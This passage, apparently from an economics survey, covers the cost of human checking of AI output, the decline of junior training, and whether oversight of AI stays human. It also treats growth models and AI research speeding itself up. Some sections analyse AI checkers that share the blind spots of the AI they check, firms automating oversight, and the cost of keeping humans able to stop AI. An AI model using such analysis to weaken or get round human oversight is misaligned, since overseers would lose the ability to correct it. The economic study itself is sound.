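where w is the checker's wage, t is the time until the truth comes out, and B is the most the firm will spend. A compiler reports an error in milliseconds, while a venture capital investment takes years to prove good or bad. It seems odd to price a check by the wait, since reading the proposal might take an hour. Catalini and his co-authors reason that whoever approves the work is answerable until the result is known. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee the outcome.

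Firms use AI wherever it costs less than a worker, whether or not they can afford the check. The harmful part of the unchecked work is

X = (1 − τ) × (1 − v) × A

where τ, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the AI does what people intended. With 1,000 units of AI labour, τ at 0.9 and v at 0.6, X is 40 units. If AI labour grows tenfold and the checkable share halves to 0.3, X rises to 700. An example would be software that passes every test but contains a security hole. It uses real resources and counts as output until the hole causes damage. Each firm pays the full cost of its own checks but bears only part of the harm when they are missing, so firms check too little. Strict liability or compulsory insurance would raise B. In an article from MIT Sloan, Catalini argues that calls to limit AI to assisting people are unlikely to survive competitive pressure.

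Catalini and colleagues describe human checking as the binding constraint on growth, but their formula implies a weaker constraint. Its exponents add up to one, which means σ is 1. Overseers' share of labour income therefore stays at 1 − α however scarce they become, and their scarcity puts no ceiling on effective labour. With α at 0.5, a hundred times more checked AI labour gives about ten times more effective labour. If σ were 0.5, with equal weights, effective labour could at most double. Human checking would cap output in their model only if v shrank towards zero as AI labour grew. They expect this to happen, but v counts the kinds of work that people can afford to check, so it does not fall just because there is more work of each kind.

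Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, includes the volume directly. When people cannot keep up,

Share checked = m + (1 − m) × V/(κG)

G is the number of items, κ is the human time each check takes, V is the human time available, and m is the share of checking that machines can do. In Gan's example, machines handle 20% of the checking and people can cover half of the rest, so the share checked is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. If AI doubles the number of items, the share checked falls to 40%. Raising m to 80% would then increase it to 85%. A firm that wants to check a large volume of AI output therefore has a strong incentive to automate the checking.

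### Who trains the next checkers

Junior staff learn to spot bad work partly by doing routine work themselves, and AI is taking over that work. Catalini and colleagues call this the missing junior loop. In their simpler version, experience grows with measurable work and practice and fades at a rate d:

Change in S = M + practice − d × S

Experience settles where gains and losses balance, at (M + practice)/d. Suppose people spend 60% of their time on measurable work and 10% on practice. If AI halves the measurable work and nobody practises more, experience eventually falls by 43%. At an unchanged wage, every check then costs 75% more, and firms can no longer afford some of the checks they used to pay for.

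Gan notes that hiring fewer juniors does not reduce the number of senior checkers until the smaller intake reaches seniority. In Gan's illustrative scenario, about 3.3% of seniors leave each year. If firms halved their junior intake today and training took ten years, the number of seniors would stay the same for ten years and be only about a quarter lower after thirty-one. AI may well learn to check before then, in which case the shortage would hardly matter. The danger is greatest if AI takes over junior work quickly but humans still have to do the checking for decades.

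Evidence for the loop is thin so far. Gan cites payroll research that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations after late 2022. But in separate hiring data, the apparent effect of AI shrank sharply once researchers accounted for remote work. Gan's own test of entry-age employment found no effect, and nobody has yet tested whether the number of checkers falls after a delay.

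Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, expect new institutions to replace the missing training. Medical residencies, legal clerkships and flight simulators already give novices supervised experience before they work alone. Such programs can thrive if experts are valuable enough, and in the opening example they would be. But whoever pays for the training must do so years before the trainee is ready, without knowing whether AI will have taken over the checking by then.

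### Does checking stay human?

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, checking AI's work stays human partly by definition. The paper counts a check as measurable work once a metric can capture it, as when software has to pass a set of automatic tests. Non-measurable work is whatever remains, so AI can never take it over, but it can shrink to almost nothing. In the paper's model, it might shrink because experts who correct an AI produce training data for the next one. The paper calls this the codifier's curse, since an expert who refuses to supply the data gains little when a competitor will supply it.

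They also allow firms to use AI as a checker, at a cost that falls as computing power grows. They assume that AI checkers make the same mistakes as the AI they check, so alignment decays much faster than it would under human checking. This assumption is plausible for two copies of one model, but they do not estimate how large the effect of shared mistakes is, and their conclusion depends on it. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 reports, of which 100 are faulty, and a human checker catches 80 of those. If an AI checker's mistakes were unrelated to the writer's and it caught 95% of faults, it would miss only 5. If it shared the writer's blind spots and caught only 70, it would miss 30, compared with the human's 20. Firms can measure this catch rate, and they can reduce shared mistakes by using a different kind of model as the checker.

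*The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) predicts that organisations will take this route. One model writes a clinical note, another checks its facts, a third checks it against policy, and people see only the cases the models flag. The hours people spend then depend on how many cases get flagged, which the firm decides when it sets the threshold.

Mathematical proof is a cleaner case because a computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. *EconCSLib* (2026) describes an AI agent that can work overnight or all day translating a research paper in economics and computation into Lean. No person has to follow the proof, but someone still has to check that the Lean statement means the same as the paper's, because a correct proof of the wrong theorem would pass the computer's check.

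Something similar applies outside mathematics. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) separates the effort of checking a result from the effort of specifying what is wanted. Perfect automatic checking removes only the effort of checking, because a test can reject a bad product strategy without specifying a good one. Human effort still grows in proportion to the amount of new work, but at a lower rate. The argument assumes that AI cannot work out what people want without being told. Models already guess unstated wishes sometimes, so machines could take over part of the specifying too.

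### If computing power is plentiful

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, starts from the assumption that AI can do everything, including the checking. People and computers can both do each kind of work:

Work done = L + Q/α

L is human labour, Q is the computing power devoted to the work, and α is now the computing power needed to do one person's share. Restrepo defines artificial general intelligence as the stage at which α is finite for every kind of work, though it can be enormous for some kinds and tiny for others. He also assumes total computing power grows without limit.

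Work is a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of that work or the value of one more unit of it. Work is supplementary if output can keep growing while both stay bounded. Restrepo's candidates for bottlenecks include energy, logistics, science, decision making and policing, and his candidates for supplementary work include crafts, hospitality, customer support and judicial work. "Bottleneck" is a broader term than "weak link". In the output formula used so far, if the amount of a task is fixed, the value of one more unit of it rises without limit as output grows, even at σ = 2, so every task is a bottleneck.

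If people do all the oversight, oversight is a bottleneck, and computers keep expanding everything else, then either growth stops or the value of one more check rises without limit. A computer could do that check with a finite amount of computing power, so eventually it is worth diverting that power from other uses. The same reasoning applies to every bottleneck, and Restrepo concludes that computers will end up doing all of them. People may keep working alongside the machines, but output no longer depends on them. Their labour is added to the contribution of computing power instead of multiplying it as it did before.

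An overseer then earns the value of the computing power that their work saves. In the opening example, an overseer's pay rose 48-fold, from $50 an hour to about $2,400. If AI learns to do the same checks with $20 of computing power an hour, that pay drops to $20. Restrepo shows that pay always drops like this when computing power is plentiful and AI learns the last task that a skill was good for. If computing power is the scarce factor instead, firms automate the checks once the overseer's pay reaches the cost of the computers, so pay never climbs as high.

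Supplementary work may stay human indefinitely, but its pay stays below what a machine replacement would cost, since otherwise firms would automate it. So people keep the job of overseeing AI only if growth does not depend on it. Restrepo's result assumes an economy that always maximises output, so it does not cover a society that chooses to give up some output to keep people in charge.

### Physical and costly bottlenecks

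Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, replies that some bottlenecks are physical. Moravec's paradox is that mathematics is easy for machines, while things like walking and handling objects are hard. Bara supposes that some essential physical task can't be automated with any amount of computing power. In an economy where σ is 1 and physical work has weight β, labour then keeps a share β of income forever. The same can happen if computing power stops growing before there is enough to automate the task.

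Bara presents this as dropping an assumption that automation costs are uniform, but Restrepo already allows them to differ between tasks. The result changes only if one of these costs is infinite or computing power is limited. If costs are finite and computing power keeps growing, automation is only delayed. In Bara's numerical example, computers take over cognitive work after about 12 years and physical work after about 92. These figures should not be taken as forecasts. The example starts with 10²² operations a year for the world's AI computers, whereas Restrepo puts the capacity of all computers at 10²¹ operations a second, or about 3 × 10²⁸ a year. Starting from Restrepo's figure, computers would take over the physical work after about 17 years. The example also covers only about half a million full-time workers, and replacing a larger number would take longer.

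The need for physical work gives overseers limited protection from automation. Some oversight may require someone to visit a building site or examine a patient, but most of it consists of reading, comparing and deciding.

Cost could protect a wider range of jobs. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision could already do, which estimated that employing people would remain cheaper for decades in some of them, even if automation costs halved every year. They also doubt that computing power will keep growing as Restrepo assumes, because chips are improving more slowly and manufacturers are nearing the limits of how small components can be. People may therefore keep doing some checks long after AI could do them in principle, if the checks are rare or need an expensive custom system. This argument is weakest where oversight matters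 most to output, because a shortage of oversight there makes even an expensive replacement worthwhile. Slow feedback doesn't favour people either, because if nobody will know for ten years whether a decision was right, an AI checker and a human expert both have to rely on foresight.

### Three reasons to keep a person

A person might keep the job of overseeing AI because they do it better, because someone must be accountable, or because people want a human to decide. *What will remain for people to do* gives a similar list for work in general: comparative advantage, a preference for human providers, and moral limits on what machines should do.

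People might keep the job of overseeing AI because they do it better, but this reason is the most exposed to progress in AI. In chess and Go, as Autor and Thompson recount, teams of people and machines briefly beat either alone, until the machines improved so much that the people added nothing. Comparative advantage could still leave checking to people if computing power were more valuable elsewhere. That argument is weaker for oversight than for digging ditches, though, because adding a second poor check does not produce a good one.

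A person who is worse than the AI on average can still help by catching faults the AI misses. In the earlier example, the good AI checker let 5 of 100 faulty reports through. A person who catches 80% of faults would find 4 of those 5 if their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, and perhaps none if the 5 were the hardest to spot. To find them, the person would have to read all 905 reports that the AI had passed. That may be worth doing for a nuclear plant but not for advertising copy. Whether it is worth doing also depends on how well people check AI in practice, which experiments have measured.

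People will remain accountable for work even as AI gets better at checking it, but the accountable person does not have to do the checking. A surgeon is accountable for an operation that relied on blood tests someone else ran. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to compete by insuring the results of AI work, and an insurer with its own money at stake would want the most reliable checker, human or not. So liability may leave the accountable person with little to do except sign off on the work, unless the law also requires that person to review it.

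Gan simply assumes that humans must always do a fixed fraction of evaluation, however capable AI becomes, because people cannot fully delegate certification and responsibility. If humans had to do half of the oversight in the opening example and AI did everything else without limit, output could grow to at most 40 times its starting level, or 80 times if the overseers freed by AI helped with the human half.

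The wish for a human to decide does not depend on who checks better, so better AI alone cannot remove it. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, expects spending to shift towards goods and services whose value depends partly on the person who provides them. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose audience wants to see human effort. A defendant might likewise want a human judge even if software made fewer mistakes. Restrepo doubts that such preferences would survive a large enough gap in quality, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked a human touch. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) warns that the market for human-made work may be worth a lot of money and still employ few people.

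People may also want humans in general to keep the power to stop AI, but individuals cannot pay for that themselves, as a defendant who wants a human judge perhaps could. A firm that keeps human overseers bears the whole cost, while everyone shares the safety. Keeping that power would therefore take a rule that binds every firm, and the rule would give up a larger share of potential output as AI improved. In the opening example, keeping oversight at human speed when machines could do it ten times faster gives up less than 5% of potential output at the start, 31% once everything else is 10 times more productive, and 76% once everything else is 100 times more productive.

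## Growth models of the whole economy

Growth economists fit the task formula to a country's economic history and then use it to project future growth. American growth has shown little sign of a takeoff so far, staying near 2% a year through the arrival of electricity, engines, antibiotics, transistors and the internet. In a Stanford interview that McDowell (2026) presents, Charles Jones hypothesizes that improvements within any one technology get harder to find, so growth would have slowed without the next big invention, and each invention only kept the old rate going. AI may be the next such invention, or it may be different because it could take over much of the search for new ideas.

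In a 2019 task model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, bottlenecks can hold growth back for a long time, but growth can explode if AI takes over all the work of producing both goods and ideas. As Charles Jones and Tonetti describe the model, machines and people never get better at any task, and automation advances at a rate the modellers choose. In a later model by Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu, machines do improve. Automation raises the share of income that goes to capital, while better machines lower it. The two effects can cancel out, so growth can stay steady for decades while machines take over more of the work.

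Early forecasts of AI's effect on productivity growth were small. In May 2024, Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices and estimated 0.7 points. Over ten years, these estimates amount to about 1% and about 7% more output. Both predate AI agents that work for hours without help, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

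### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti ask how much of past growth came from machines taking over tasks. They measure growth by total factor productivity, the part of output growth not explained by added labour and capital. It averaged 1.2% a year in American private business from 1950 to 2023.

They set σ at 0.3, based on studies of how easily capital replaces labour, because they have no direct estimate for tasks. One survey of those studies arrives at 0.3, and two recent papers find values between 0.4 and 0.7. These figures are upper limits for σ, because they include firms' ability to automate more tasks when wages rise. The history of computing also suggests that σ is below 1. The share of income paid to information technology fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power became vastly more plentiful. However, the data come from December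 2024 and miss most of the spending on AI data centres.

The automated share is harder to measure, and Jones and Tonetti call their method "heroic". They used Deep Research, an AI research tool from OpenAI, to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one in different years. The list included only tasks that people could do and that firms already needed at the start of the period. By these estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year, firms automated an average of 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

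Jones and Tonetti then split productivity growth into two parts:

Productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × machines' lead

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks, plus any general improvement unrelated to automation. The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs.

To find the baseline, Jones and Tonetti start from growth in labour's effectiveness, which the national accounts put at 2.3% a year. They then subtract the effect of people crowding into fewer tasks, which also raised the human ceiling when freed workers moved. At σ = 0.3, losing 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year adds 1.7/0.7, or 2.4 percentage points. That leaves a baseline of about −0.1%, so either people hardly improved at individual tasks or something else cancelled out their progress. The result is less strange given that the accounts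 have already removed the effect of better education. Jones and Tonetti ask how much better a graduate today would be at inverting a matrix by hand than one in 1950.

Since the baseline is about zero, machines must account for nearly all of the 1.2%. Capital's share of income averaged 35%, so the machines' lead comes to 3.6 points a year. That figure is a minimum if firms tend to automate tasks that take more labour than average. Jones and Tonetti defend that assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard are often easy for machines.

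In this model, automating a task does not immediately raise productivity. A firm switches when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so the switch itself saves no money. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have.

To measure that later gain, Jones and Tonetti ask what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but existing machines had kept improving. At least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. Machines would have become extremely good at a third of the tasks, but capital's share of income would have shrunk almost to zero, and further improvements would hardly have mattered. The same freeze removes 28% of growth in farming. For the other industries, the freeze starts in 1987 and removes 57% of growth in motor vehicles, 50% in retail and in software, and 20% in computers.

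### How firm is the 87%?

The result depends heavily on two numbers that nobody knows well. The table shows what happens in private business when they change.

| Assumption | Baseline, % a year | Machines' lead, points a year | Growth lost by freezing automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 57% |
| σ = 0.3 | −0.1 | 3.6 | 87% |
| σ = 0.5 | −0.9 | 6.2 | 134% |
| σ = 0.3, automation rate halved | 1.1 | 0.1 | not given |

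The σ = 0.5 row is hard to believe because it would mean that people's skills or general productivity fell by nearly 1% a year for seven decades. Either σ is below 0.5 or the measured automation rate is too high.

The last row is more damaging because the estimated lead of machines over labour nearly vanishes if Deep Research overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two. Jones and Tonetti leave the final cell blank, but with a lead that small, the minimum loss from the freeze under their formula is less than 5%. Overstating the pace that much is quite possible. The tool had to judge, for example, what fraction of an industry had automated a task in 1957, and Jones and Tonetti have not yet repeated the exercise often enough to give margins of error.

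The figures also changed between drafts. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti put the machines' lead at 5 points or more in every sector. The February summary in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) attributed "around half" of past growth to automation, and the 87% figure appeared in March. The draft's first page includes a warning that the numbers may change. The size of the result seems less certain than its direction, which is that improving the same few machines forever cannot sustain growth if tasks are weak links.

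### Unlimited software and unlimited thinking

The same model gives a quick estimate of what AI could add if it did certain tasks without limit. If those tasks now account for a share s of total cost, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

This is the human ceiling for workers who stay put, with the automated share replaced by the cost share, which is much easier to observe. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so at σ = 0.3, unlimited software would raise output by only 0.9%.

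Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive tasks, meaning anything a person could do remotely on a computer, account for one third of income. Labour receives about two thirds of income, and they treat half of that as pay for cognitive work. Their March draft gives the gain as 18%. The formula gives 19%, and Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports the same figure from Jones's published essay.

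This calculation leaves idle the workers whose tasks AI has taken over, which earned half of all wages. Suppose instead that they move to the remaining labour tasks and are as productive there as the people already doing them. Labour on those tasks doubles. If capital stays fixed, output rises by only 48%, because twice as many builders, nurses and electricians have to share the same buildings and equipment. If capital doubled as well, the gain would be 138%.

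| σ | Unlimited software | Unlimited cognitive work, freed workers idle | Freed workers move, capital fixed | Freed workers move, capital doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% | 30% | 121% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 48% | 138% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 100% | 200% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% | 368% | 575% |

A software engineer would need time to become a good electrician. But even if the freed workers were only half as productive as the others, output would still rise by 39% at σ = 0.3 with capital fixed. The 19% is therefore close to a worst case for how well people adjust. However, it rests on the generous assumption that AI is infinitely productive at every cognitive task.

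Spread over thirty years, a gain of 19% adds about 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, 48% adds 1.3, and 138% adds 2.9. The largest gain would more than double the American growth rate during that period. Each gain is a one-time increase in output, so the faster growth would end after the thirty years.

### Running the model forward

In the second half of their paper, Jones and Tonetti model automation as self-reinforcing. Firms spend part of their output on research, which produces ideas that improve machines. Better machines then take over more tasks in both research and production. New ideas also get harder to find as more are discovered.

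There are two versions of the simulation, both starting in 2020. One continues past patterns, with machines improving 3.6 points a year faster than people. In the other, every machine in the economy improves as quickly as those in the computer industry, where machines improved 9.5 points a year faster than people.

| | Past patterns | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
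| Growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | 6.1% by 2030, 9.6% by 2040 |
| Income compared with the old trend | 13% higher in 2060 | 2.4 times as high in 2040 |

In the computer case, growth would be several times its historical rate within twenty years, and income would become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. No real economy can have infinite income, so the result means that growth would keep accelerating until something outside the model stopped it.

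American growth since 2020 has not matched the 4% to 6% simulated in the computer case, so the simulation's dates are not a forecast. The simulation implies that an explosion would come about forty years after all machines began to improve at the assumed pace. If they began today, it would come in the 2060s.

Whether growth explodes depends on how strongly the loop feeds back. Jones and Tonetti summarise this in one number, Φ (phi). When total output rises by 1%, the extra research and automation eventually raise output per person by Φ%. If Φ is below 1, the loop fades, and in the long run income per person grows at

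Long-run growth = Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ)

If Φ is above 1, each round of growth produces a larger one, and growth becomes explosive. Φ is 2.06 based on computers, well above that threshold, and 0.95 based on past patterns, just below it. With population growing by 1% a year, a Φ of 0.95 still implies long-run growth of 1% × 0.95/0.05, or 19% a year. But the transition to that rate would be so slow that hardly anyone alive today would notice it.

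Because Φ is this close to the threshold, long-run growth is also very sensitive to the measured automation rate. Halving that rate in Jones and Tonetti's approximate formula for Φ, with everything else unchanged, reduces Φ to about 0.57. Long-run growth would then be 1.3% a year, slower than today.

The number of tasks that machines can never do hardly matters at first. Jones and Tonetti compare a case in which machines eventually do everything, one in which about 3% of tasks always need people, and one in which the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. If past patterns continue, the three cases are indistinguishable for 75 years. After that, growth explodes under full automation, but permanent human tasks reduce it to 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people improve. Their examples of tasks that could stay human for decades include calming a patient with dementia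 at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. If 5% of tasks stayed human forever and machines did the rest without limit, output would end up 3.6 times as high and then grow only as fast as people got better at the remaining 5%.

Newer projections barely change the slow case but make the fast one faster. Jones's May 2026 slides put income 15% above trend in 2060 if past patterns continue, compared with 13% in the March draft and 19% in Jones's February slides. In the computer case, growth now reaches 13% by 2040, enough to double output in under six years, compared with 9.6% before.

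### What the critics dispute

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that nothing in the model is specific to AI. A growth economist would have recognised all of its parts ten years ago. Coey wrote before the March draft, but most of the criticisms still apply to it.

Coey's most important objection is that the simulations use a single stock of ideas that improves machines at every task in the same proportion, whereas firms have a strong incentive to direct research at bottlenecks because bottlenecks are expensive. Such research could shorten the long tail of human tasks a good deal. But research cannot remove a bottleneck that comes from the law or from the time a clinical trial takes, and some tasks may have stayed human because years of effort have failed to automate them.

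*Data-Driven Automation* partly supports both sides. In its model, data from one task can help machines at others, and a planner could direct data collection towards the tasks where it would help most. But the paper finds that when full automation does come, its last stretch is always slow. The share of tasks left to people falls according to a power law, so each halving takes longer than the one before. Despite this long tail of human tasks, growth can become explosive once capital accumulates, while wages stagnate.

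Coey also suggests counting AI agents as a separate kind of worker, whose numbers grow with investment. This would change less than it seems to, because Jones and Tonetti already let machines replace people completely within a task, and an AI agent is a machine in that sense. The speed at which agents spread to new tasks could change the result, and the computer case is meant to allow for that. Coey's worry about old data is harder to answer. The model's parameters come from decades in which no machine could do general office work, and AI may change some of them, for example by making it easier for scientists to find and combine earlier work. Coey admits that suggesting such extensions is much easier than building them.

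Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, heard Jones present the work and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. McCluskey accepts the model's basic structure and thinks it would produce that number with different inputs. The version McCluskey cites sets σ at 0.2, even lower than in March, but McCluskey argues that σ stops mattering once the remaining weak links are no longer human. They then disagree about how fast automation proceeds. On the March figures, people still do 19% of tasks and lose 1.7% of those each year, so their share would take about forty years to halve. McCluskey expects machines to outperform people by around 2030 at every task that growth requires, including physical ones.

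That forecast depends on robots. McCluskey cites METR's time horizons as evidence that AI is becoming general, and argues that the same progress will carry over to physical work, where ordinary hardware engineering is now the main obstacle. But the time horizons come largely from software tasks, so they are weak evidence of how long it takes to build millions of robots and get them working in hospitals and old houses. McCluskey's case is much stronger for cognitive work. Jones and Tonetti's records end between 2017 and 2023, before most of the progress that McCluskey has in mind.

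The fixed list of tasks is also disputed. Jones and Tonetti chose it because, when σ is below 1, adding a new essential task can lower output, which seems the wrong way to describe an invention. But a fixed list also prevents the economy from ever dropping an awkward task. If factories can redesign a car so that nobody has to thread wires through its frame, they can remove a weak link without automating it.

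σ can also still matter after machines replace human labour. In the interview McDowell presents, Jones said the weak links in the model are always human, but that land and natural resources could be weak links too. McCluskey expects energy to be one. If a machine-run economy needs energy, land and computing power together, and one of them grows slowly, a low σ holds output back just as it did when labour was the scarce input. Jones and Tonetti leave these limits out, so the explosion in their computer case arrives too early, if anything.

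### Models that allow faster growth

GATE, a simulator that the research group Epoch AI released in 2025, instead ties the share of tasks that are automated to the computing power that goes into AI. Investors buy computing power, AI takes over more tasks, and the extra output pays for further investment. Jones and Tonetti list GATE among the models in which automating the production of both goods and ideas can lead to explosive growth.

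Both models are built on tasks and include a feedback loop from output to automation, but they project the pace of automation differently. Jones and Tonetti assume that tasks will be automated in a pattern that fits the years since 1950, even when the machines improve faster. In GATE, the pace depends on how much computing power each further task requires and how quickly investors supply it. If the remaining tasks need only a little more than today's AI models use, most of them could be automated within a few years. If some need vastly more, automation slows in GATE too. Nobody has measured these requirements for tasks that AI cannot yet do, so GATE's projections are also uncertain.

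In Restrepo's model, described earlier, once AI has taken over all the bottleneck work, output rises in proportion to computing power, so the economy can grow only about as fast as its stock of computers. Fast growth after that point would need chip factories and power stations to expand at the same pace.

All these models treat research as one activity within a large economy. If AI speeds up AI research first, as a later section discusses, automation could accelerate well before the effect shows up in national output.

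### Slow benefits and fast harms

Jones thinks weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its dangers. Making seventeen links of a twenty-link chain infinitely strong may help only modestly, but cutting any one link makes the chain useless.

In the formula with σ = 0.3, an unlimited supply of an input that makes up 2% of costs raises output by only 0.9%, but cutting its supply by 90% lowers output by about half. The actual loss would depend on backups and on how quickly people found workarounds, but an attack could happen in an afternoon, and backups and workarounds take time to arrange.

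In the Stanford interview on McDowell's page, Jones recalls being reassured at first by the slow simulations, because they seemed to leave twenty or thirty years to prepare. Jones then realized that the dangers could come before the benefits. Jones's examples are a model, or a person using one, hacking the electricity grid or wiping out the balances at a large bank. Jones is now probably more worried than a year earlier, and the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model added to the concern.

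This argument is more convincing for some harms than for others. Hacking takes place entirely on computers, so an AI that is good enough at software can carry out every step. Jones also fears that someone will use AI to design a lethal virus that spreads before anyone shows symptoms. That plan has weak links, because the attacker may have to obtain materials, make the virus in a laboratory and test it. These steps slow an attacker just as clinical trials slow a drug company. Governments can also guard these steps while they work on other defenses.

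In the May slides, Jones estimates how much prevention would be worth. American policy often values a statistical life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. That is more than a year's output per person, or roughly 5% of output a year when spread over two decades. Jones notes that this estimate leaves out how well the spending would work. He still considers $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of American output, easy to justify.

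### What recent forecasting errors say about weak links

Forecasters have recently been too cautious about AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and things they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

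In March 2025, Todd argued in an article that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, and many readers accused the article of repeating company hype. Todd predicted that four things would keep improving AI through 2028: initial training, reinforcement learning, more computing time for each answer, and software that lets models act as agents. By Todd's account, all four have done so so far. Todd's forecasts were better than most, but they still underestimated how capable AI would be by the end of 2026.

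*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, overestimated the pace of progress. It described AI research automating itself within about two years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they revised to about 75% in July 2026. Both had worked on the scenario, so they were grading their own work, but they still reported that it had been too fast. Actual progress has been between what the superforecasters predicted and what *AI 2027* described, and rather closer to *AI 2027*.

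These results are evidence against slow automation, at least of cognitive work. Anyone who assumes that people will keep losing only 1.7% of their tasks each year now needs to explain why AI's skills are growing so much faster than forecasters expected. One explanation is that firms can take a long time to reorganise around a skill after a model masters it, as they did with electricity.

The results are much weaker evidence about σ. When a model masters a skill sooner than expected, one task becomes abundant early, and in a weak-link economy an abundant task adds little to output. AI can therefore improve rapidly on tests for years while growth stays at 2%, without contradicting Jones and Tonetti.

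AI's share of total spending would be a better test. If AI keeps getting cheaper while doing a fixed set of tasks, a σ below 1 implies that this share should eventually fall, as the share for computers did after 2000. If the share rose while prices fell, either AI would be moving into new tasks quickly or tasks would be easier to substitute for one another than Jones and Tonetti assume. Spending data alone could not show which explanation was right, but records of which tasks workers have stopped doing could.

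## Models of AI research speeding itself up

AI research could accelerate rapidly while the wider economy keeps growing at about 2% a year. Researchers do nearly all their work on computers, they often have a clear measure of whether a change has helped, and AI companies know their own workflows in detail. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, write that companies may well automate AI research before most other work. By August 2026, AI was completing 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% in March.

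A company can also use an improved model to develop its successor almost immediately, whereas a better chip may have to wait years for a factory. The rest of the economy benefits later, because a model that writes excellent training code still can't wire a house. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, calls this a "double bottleneck", in which weak links slow research in each field and the parts of the economy that improve least then hold back total output.

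A takeoff in software might still spread to other sectors. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research sectors that improve one another and an economy that spends part of its extra output on more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors leads to runaway growth within six years. This result holds despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

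### The basic loop

AI researchers find ways to run the same AI on less computing power, and a company uses the savings to run more AI researchers. But ideas also get harder to find. For example, a company can remove the duplicated text from its training data only once.

Economists summarise the balance using the returns to research, which is the number of times AI efficiency doubles when total research to date doubles. To keep up the pace, the AI workforce must also double over that period. It grows 2.8-fold with returns of 1.5, so progress speeds up, but only 1.4-fold with returns of 0.5, so progress slows down.

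Chan and colleagues cite estimated returns of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if AI did all the research, returns stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 18 months. AI would then improve as much in five weeks as it now does in a year. Tadepalli asks whether a takeoff could begin earlier, while people still do some of the research tasks.

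### Capability and efficiency

In the usual model of research, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The same goes for copies of a weak AI model.

Tadepalli therefore splits AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of research AI produces per unit of computing power on those tasks. If AI gets better at a task it already does, that counts as a gain in efficiency, because Tadepalli treats doing better work and using less computing power as interchangeable within a task.

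AI technology, A, improves according to

Progress = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

R is research capacity, the amount of research that people and AI can do together, and δ is a constant. λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. As A rises, the human share of tasks shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ), and efficiency grows in proportion to A^η. With hardware and staff fixed, a software-driven takeoff happens only if both of these are above 1:

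Efficiency returns = λη/β

Capability returns = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

The term 1 − σ comes from the human ceiling. At Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, halving the human share of tasks raises the ceiling 5.9-fold, so even fairly slow automation can meet the capability condition.

Neither kind of progress makes up for a lack of the other. If AI can do half of the research tasks, research capacity can never exceed 5.9 times what the staff could do alone, even if the AI costs nothing to run. If AI can do every task but the company has only enough computing power to match its existing staff, capacity can at most double, because learning new tasks spreads the existing AI labour more thinly without adding to it. In the long run, the smaller of the two returns determines the pace of progress.

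### Is AI getting cheap enough, fast enough?

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research staff. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, based on an average of four published estimates, and staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. Efficiency therefore doubles 1.33 times a year and staff 1.24 times, which gives returns of 1.07. This means each doubling of research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the factor of 2 needed to keep up the pace.

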